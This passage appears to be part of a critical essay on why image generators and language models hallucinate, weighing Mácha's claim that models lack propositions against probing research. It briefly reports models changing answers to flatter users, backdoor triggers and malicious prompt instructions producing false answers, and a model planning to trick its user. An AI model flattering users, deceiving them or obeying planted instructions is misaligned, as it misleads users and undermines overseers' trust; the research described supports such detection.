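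In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a newer model, which it said offered sharper details and more reliable editing (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). It also said people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools. GenExam and IGenBench predate this model, so their scores probably understate what image models could do by late 2026. But even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 30 million wrong pictures for every 3 billion meant to show facts.

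### Why generators draw things that aren't so

Image generators sometimes produce things that never appear in their training data, such as hands with six fingers. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) gives an early explanation for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. It defines hallucinations without mentioning truth. If *q*(*x*) is how likely the image *x* is among real data, the set of hallucinations is

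*H*(*q*) = {*x* : *q*(*x*) < *ε*}

where *ε* is zero or extremely small. The study found that diffusion models often produce such images by blending. Given two realistic examples *x* and *y*, a model may output *θx* + (1 − *θ*)*y*, with *θ* between 0 and 1, even though real data contain nothing like the mixture. This tends to happen between nearby modes, which are clusters of common examples.

To see why, suppose the training data consist of the numbers −1 and 1, equally often, and we add random noise with standard deviation *σ*. Given a noisy value *z*, the best estimate of the original number is tanh(*z*/*σ*²). When *σ* is 0.1, this estimate jumps from −0.96 at *z* = −0.02 to 0.96 at *z* = 0.02. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope, so its estimates are near 0 when *z* is near 0. Some samples then get stuck near 0, and the model outputs numbers that were not in the training data.

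Blending might explain why "Oregon" became "Onegon", since "r" and "n" have similar shapes, but it hardly explains "Gelahbrin". Also, not all image generators use diffusion. Because the definition compares images with the training data and not with the facts, it doesn't identify which pictures are false. An ordinary view of the Taj Mahal is well within the training data, but it is false as a picture of Delhi. A generator that draws a convincing new animal on request has produced something unlike its data, but it hasn't made a mistake.

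*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared image generators' scores on 100 prompts they could handle from memory with their scores on 651 that required outside knowledge. Qwen-Image-2 scored 39.1 points lower on the second set, while GPT-Image-2, which can search the web, scored only 0.1 points lower. The study concludes that the other models' scores fell sharply because they lacked knowledge, not because they couldn't render the images.

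Some of that drop is guaranteed, because the study chose the first set from prompts on which generators did well. The generators' ability to draw may also suffer on the harder prompts. The study calls image quality and physical plausibility "comparatively high" on those prompts, but the scores it cites for one model are 36.8 and 48.6 out of 100. Still, GPT-Image-2's steady score shows that a generator can handle the harder prompts, and search is a likely reason for that score.

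Yu and colleagues tested the role of knowledge more directly by rewriting 240 prompts to spell out the relevant facts as visual instructions. The share of pictures that passed rose from 27.1 to 40.8 per cent. So missing or unused knowledge was part of the problem, but most pictures failed even when the prompt supplied the facts. Yu and colleagues caution that the rewritten prompts also changed how many instructions the models had to follow.

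The map of US states is an even clearer case. GPT-5 could list the states correctly, so the system as a whole had the information, but the picture didn't reflect it. The cause of the errors in the African map is harder to determine, because someone would have to ask the same system where Nigeria is.

Other errors probably come from learned associations. *Synthetic History* (2025) prompted diffusion models to show people doing everyday activities in different periods and found headphones in images of the eighteenth century and a laptop in an image of the 1930s. A model trained on many pictures of people listening to music with headphones may add them whatever the period, just as a captioning model may mention a spoon when the picture shows only a cup.

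### Errors that sentences can capture

One sentence can fully describe a wrong label, such as "The map labels a place in the Sahara as Nigeria, and Nigeria isn't there." Headphones in a picture of the eighteenth century are equally easy to report. A slightly distorted coastline is harder to describe. Suppose a map draws a coast through 500 points, and each is a few kilometres out in a different direction. "The coast is slightly wrong" is true of this map, but also of many other bad maps. To say exactly what is wrong with this one, we would have to list the 500 drawn positions and the 500 correct ones. If every point were five kilometres too far east, one sentence would be enough.

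The list leaves out no information, like the photograph written out pixel by pixel, so propositions can capture even this error. But someone reading a thousand positions might not notice that a bay was missing.

This matters for automatic checks, because most of the benchmarks turn a picture into questions and answers. A yes-or-no question works well for a label, but for a graded error somebody has to decide how large an error is acceptable. Tang and colleagues ask whether the sizes in a chart match the data, and count any ambiguous or partial match as a failure. But the model that checks the chart may miss a bar that is 1 per cent too tall.

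Checking a picture with questions also misses errors that no question covers. A picture has to include details that the prompt never mentioned, and any of them can be wrong. *Synthetic History* uses a language model to suggest anachronisms for each prompt, then asks whether each one appears, so it can't find an anachronism that the language model didn't suggest. Yu and colleagues partly address this by adding questions about unexpected details after seeing the picture, but they don't count the answers in the main score.

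The checking model makes mistakes too. Yu and colleagues found that theirs caught 80 per cent of the errors that people had marked, and 74 per cent when they ran it again. GPT 5.5 caught 69 per cent. Historical pictures may be especially hard to check. *AnachroBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on historical photographs with out-of-place objects added. The models' ability to identify objects changed little, but they did much worse when they had to relate the objects to the historical setting. A checker can therefore identify an out-of-place object without recognising that it is an error.

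Tan's benchmark avoids some of these problems by comparing pictures with pictures. For a map, researchers could lay the generated coastline over an accurate one and measure the average distance between them. This would give the graded accuracy that Crane had in mind, and it would detect a missing bay without a specific question about bays. But it wouldn't detect that the label "Nigeria" was in the wrong place, so checking a labelled map also requires questions about the names.

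## Whether models hallucinate because they lack propositions

GPT-5 could list the American states correctly in writing and still draw a map with nearly every name wrong, so a system can produce something false even when it has the right information. This is a problem for Mácha's claim, in *Language Without Propositions*, that language models hallucinate mainly because they have no proper way of representing facts. The idea comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that neural networks blend things that tend to occur together in their training data, and that there is "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition".

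Mácha's argument has four premises:

1. Hallucination is a failure to produce truths.
2. To avoid it, a model must represent truth internally.
3. To represent truth, it must represent the things that are true or false, which are propositions.
4. Current language models don't properly represent propositions.

Mácha concludes that the lack of propositions is the primary cause of hallucination, but he doesn't think supplying them would cure it completely. A model could have well-formed propositions and still get many of them wrong because its training text or its user was wrong. He treats that as a separate problem about where a model gets its truths.

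### Independent propositions

Propositions in Mácha's sense are separate, recombinable units, and an engineer has to be able to change one without changing the others. Current models seem to do worst on this last requirement. In an experiment Mácha cites, De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the correction made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

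Mácha's remedy is to build "atomic" propositions into the model, ideally with one vector for each. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where propositions are atomic if the truth of one never depends on the truth of another. The vectors would be at right angles to each other, so that changing one would leave the others unchanged, and the model would combine them into more complex claims. He presents this as a research programme, not a working design.

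A space can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one such space could hold only 4,096 fully independent propositions, too few to record the birthday of everyone in a small town. Far more propositions fit if the directions are only nearly at right angles, but then changing one proposition slightly changes others, which is the interference Mácha wants to remove.

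Wittgenstein found another difficulty. "This cup is red all over" and "This cup is green all over" can't both be true, but a system that stored them independently could mark both as true. Wittgenstein eventually gave up on atomic propositions. Mácha knows this and would allow "slightly interdependent" units where they are useful. That is sensible, but it weakens his explanation, because if some interdependence is harmless, interdependence alone can't be what makes models hallucinate.

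### Accuracy without a representation of truth

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" fails to produce truths but doesn't hallucinate, so the first premise should say that hallucination is the production of falsehoods. Mácha also writes at one point that hallucination *is* the problem of representing truth. If that were a definition, his conclusion would follow trivially and wouldn't explain why models get birthdays wrong.

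A camera is a counterexample to the second premise. It takes accurate pictures of a table without representing anything as true. The pictures are accurate because of how the camera responds to light. Similarly, a program that copied sentences from a reliable encyclopedia would output truths without being able to tell true sentences from false ones.

Mácha could make the best case for the premise by replying that a camera has an easier task than a language model. A camera records the one scene in front of it, whereas a language model learns from text that contains both truths and falsehoods, and has to answer questions that the text never answered. A camera also can't detect when its lens is dirty. To withhold unsupported answers, a model needs some internal difference between answers it has grounds for and answers it generates without grounds. A model with a separate entry for every birthday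 it had learned could detect that one was missing and report it.

But it supports only a weaker premise. The mouse with a map of acorns acts on a state that can be true or false, without needing any representation of truth. Similarly, a model needs states that are about the facts and that control what it writes, but it doesn't need to label those states as true.

Mácha also moves too quickly from truth-bearers to propositions. He grants in a footnote that maps and pictures can be truth-bearers, but restricts his argument to propositions because language models output text. However, the form of a model's output doesn't determine the form of the internal state that produces it. For example, a model with an accurate internal map of Africa could use it to write true sentences about which countries share a border.

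### Propositions that probes recover

The most direct evidence against the fourth premise comes from the method that Chalmers praised for recovering facts such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) give a model a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Probes for names and occupations find the four words but don't show which belong together. To pair them, Feng and colleagues identify a "binding subspace", a set of directions along which the vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar but those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. This gives two propositions, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

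Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They then tested cases where malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias led models to give answers that contradicted the text. The propositions recovered by the probes still matched the text. These cases count against Mácha's explanation as well as his premise, because the model gives a false answer even though it has the right proposition.

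The method is limited to kinds of fact that researchers choose in advance, and Chalmers calls it "highly regimented". The facts also come from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model has a proposition about the capital of Namibia, which it would have to recall from training. Such propositions also don't seem to have a fixed location in the model. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a subspace that encodes relations between entities, but its position varied in a consistent way from one context to another.

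*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported that the internal states of two older models, BART and T5, tracked the changing properties and relations of things in a text. Editing these states predictably changed what the models wrote.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can appear to contain only a jumble of concepts. A model's plan to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to trick the model, but only the first should worry a safety team. Dawlah and colleagues wrote sets of sentences in which the same person was sometimes acting and sometimes acted on, and varied the word order so that it couldn't reveal the person's role. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the full activity identified who did what almost perfectly, even for pairs of people left out of the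 probes' training.

They then ran the probes on the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of a model's activity that researchers can translate directly into words. The probes did worse there than on a random part of the same size. Someone who examined only the workspace would therefore find roughly what Pinker described, even though the rest of the model's activity contained the missing structure.

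### Directions for truth

Other researchers have looked for a representation of truth itself. They train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and call the direction it learns a truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they barely beat chance when the model had changed its answer to please a user. Given one such answer and one honest answer, they identified the dishonest one only about 55 per cent of the time. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

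The model does encode a general truth direction, but it may not use it. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activity along various directions and measured how the odds of right answers over wrong ones changed. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The effects were minimal when the model already gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

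Truth directions are also less reliable for facts that a model has to work out. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that probes in Llama-3.1-8B classified statements like "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But up to the tenth layer, the same probes got negated statements backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, so they must have been responding to something other than truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

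True and false statements were harder to tell apart when they involved counting. On statements about how many of five cities are in a certain country, a probe trained on that task was right 82 per cent of the time, while one trained on lists of two cities was right only 57 per cent of the time. This gives Mácha some support, because he is mainly interested in claims that go beyond the training text. But Poulis and colleagues looked only for linear directions at the end of each statement, and they acknowledge that models may encode truth in a more complicated or scattered way.

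Some probes are used to predict whether a model's output is right, but they may detect little that isn't already evident from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 per cent of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. The same caution applies to *HALP* (2026), which uses a vision-language model's internal states to predict the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything. Such a probe may be detecting a representation of missing evidence, or only that the question is hard.

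### Visual evidence that models have but don't use

If a vision-language model says a red traffic light is green, it either failed to register the red or registered it and didn't use it. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often each happens. It converts the vectors for the part of the image that shows the object into rankings of words, then uses a probe to tell whether the right word, such as "red", stands out from competing words. On over 6,000 photographs, evidence for the right word was present but unused in an estimated 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors about colour, material and shape, and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Lower bounds that allow for mistakes by the probe were 77.5 and 61.0 per cent.

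As a check, the study increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected the evidence as when it hadn't.

These figures suggest that most of the errors don't come from a missing representation. But Mácha could reply that the researchers gave the probe the traffic light's location. Finding signs of "red" and "traffic light" in the same part of the image isn't the same as finding the proposition that the light is red. On a map, however, putting two marks in the same place is enough to attribute both properties to the same thing. The probe may therefore have found a truth-bearer of the map-like kind that Mácha accepts, even if it isn't a proposition.

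Vision-language models seem to use places in this way. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* copied activity from a model's run on one picture of three squares into its run on another. Copying at some of the later layers made Qwen2-VL-7B name the colour of the square at the copied position in the second picture. Copying at layers after those made it name the colour from the first picture. So the model first picks out a position and then looks up the colour there. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) similarly found that models use visual space to keep track of which features belong together. Position works like a name, as it does in Greenberg's account of maps. Strengthening the layout information across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of wrong answers about everyday photographs.

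One kind of visual error fits Mácha's explanation better. According to *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), a model looking for a red L among green Ls and red Ts can confuse them because objects that share a feature have overlapping vectors. A separate code for every combination would prevent this, but ten colours and 26 letters would then need 260 codes instead of 36, and a model that had never seen a purple Q would have no code for it. Mácha wants units that are both independent and recombinable, but a design that improves one of these properties can make the other worse.

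### What Chalmers meant by a middle layer

Mácha has another reason to distrust the propositions that researchers have found. He says that Chalmers places them in a "middle layer", which "is constituted during post-training" by optimisation and model editing. If so, they were added late to a system designed without them.

This misdescribes what Chalmers wrote. The phrase comes from his account of causal tracing, the method behind Meng and colleagues' experiment with the Eiffel Tower. In that experiment, a middle layer, meaning one partway between input and output, mattered most for restoring the answer "Paris", apart from the last layer before the output. Meng and colleagues found this layer in an already trained network and edited it only afterwards. Chalmers does mention post-training, but in reply to the objection that language models don't value truth.

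The Othello network also shows that post-training isn't necessary. It was trained only to predict moves, yet it developed a representation of the board. When Li and colleagues edited a single disc in that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. Mácha is right that editing a large language model can damage unrelated facts, but the damage may come from a crude editing method rather than from how the model stored the facts.

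### Charity and unreliability

Mácha's other objection to Chalmers is that the "massive falsity" of language models' output prevents us from interpreting them as having beliefs. The objection relies on Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can work out what someone means only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Davidson thought that if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs "or as saying anything".

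Chalmers answers a similar objection by noting that people also give many wrong answers. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. If its answer depends on the wording, it may have no stable belief, but people are sometimes in that position too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this state "in-between believing".

Chalmers has the stronger argument. Whether models' output is massively false is an empirical question, and Mácha doesn't count how many of their claims are false. A model that invents someone's birthday usually still knows that people have one birthday a year and that April has 30 days. Davidson's background of agreement includes ordinary truths like these.

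Using charity to explain hallucination also creates a tension. If a model fails Davidson's test so badly that its output expresses no propositions, the output isn't false either. Mácha could answer that the words have their ordinary English meanings whatever produces them, just as a misprinted timetable can be false without having beliefs. But then we can identify hallucinations without deciding whether models have beliefs, and the charity argument doesn't help explain them.

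Mácha also says that human mistakes are different because people have a system of beliefs they can use to justify what they say, while a model produces everything by the same statistical process. This assumes that the process doesn't create such a system, which the probing experiments are meant to test. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that systems often need to track the truth to achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. Predicting text could be one of those goals. Training that rewards guessing may still make a model assert things it has no belief about.

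### Generalised propositions for text and images

Mácha says that representing "generalized propositions" would be crucial for combating hallucination in systems that combine text and images. He doesn't say what this would involve, but models' errors suggest some requirements. Given the photograph of the red cup, the system would need to attach the colour to the cup, not just register that something is red. It would need a rule about what blanks mean, to distinguish a table with no spoon from one where a jug might be hiding a spoon. It would also have to track whether information came from the photograph or the user, because a model that sees three waterlilies but describes four after the user mentions four has confused the two. It would have to distinguish a spoon that the user wants in a drawing from one that is really there.

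The representation would also have to control both the system's sentences and its pictures, which may be the hardest requirement. Wang and colleagues found that a small model can learn to write much better maps of a scene and still answer hardly any more questions correctly. If most visual errors occur because the model doesn't use evidence it already has, adding another representation that it doesn't use will achieve little.

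*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) offers one hint that combining text and images can help. It compared models on text that described several objects. Models trained only on text mostly matched items by their position in the text, while those also trained on images matched them by content. Training on images had apparently made the models handle text more symbolically.

To test the proposal, researchers could train three versions of a model on the same data. A "record" version would build a single description of each scene, in any format, and have to use it to produce both captions and drawings. A "padded" version would get the same amount of extra computation but no training to make its extra vectors accurate. An ordinary version would have neither the description nor the extra computation. The researchers would then count the false details in the captions and drawings, and also the true ones,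 because a model can avoid errors just by including fewer details.

If the record version made fewer errors than the padded one while giving as much true detail, the next step would be to delete the cup from the record. This should remove the cup from both the caption and the drawing but leave the plate in both. If the cup stayed, the improvement must have come from something other than the record. A test of Mácha's more specific proposal about atomic propositions would be to split the record into independent entries and check whether errors fell further.

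### Propositions as pictures

Mácha also mentions an alternative view that propositions are pictures. In the *Tractatus*, a proposition pictures a possible situation structurally and need not look like it. Its parts stand for things, and the arrangement of the parts shows how the things are arranged. For example, if someone writes "cup spoon" to mean that the cup is to the left of the spoon, the order of the words pictures the order of the objects.

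Mácha thinks this could rescue Chalmers's position, but leaves the idea for future work. If a proposition only has to share a structure with a situation, the patterns a model learns from text might share that structure. The Othello network's board would be a clear example. But shared structure is too common to be enough. Nine light switches on a wall can match the nine cells of the valley map, with "on" for woods and "off" for bare ground, but they don't represent the valley unless someone uses them that way. So a picture theory would still need something like Harding's condition that the system uses the state.

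On this theory, putting a town in the wrong place on a map and writing a false sentence about its location would be the same kind of error, because both representations arrange their parts in a way that doesn't match the world. Calling one error pictorial and the other propositional would mark only a difference in format. That difference could still matter to an engineer, because a drawing of a cup has to put it somewhere, so an image generator can be forced to invent a position that a caption could leave out.

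But the theory doesn't guarantee the independence that Mácha wants. On the map of 200 towns, 400 coordinates are enough to fix every distance, so most of the distances depend on others. The coordinates of different towns can vary independently, but a town can't be in two places at once, just as the cup can't be two colours at once. So even if propositions are pictures, an ordinary map isn't made of atomic propositions, and a system that represented scenes in this way wouldn't have the independence he proposes.
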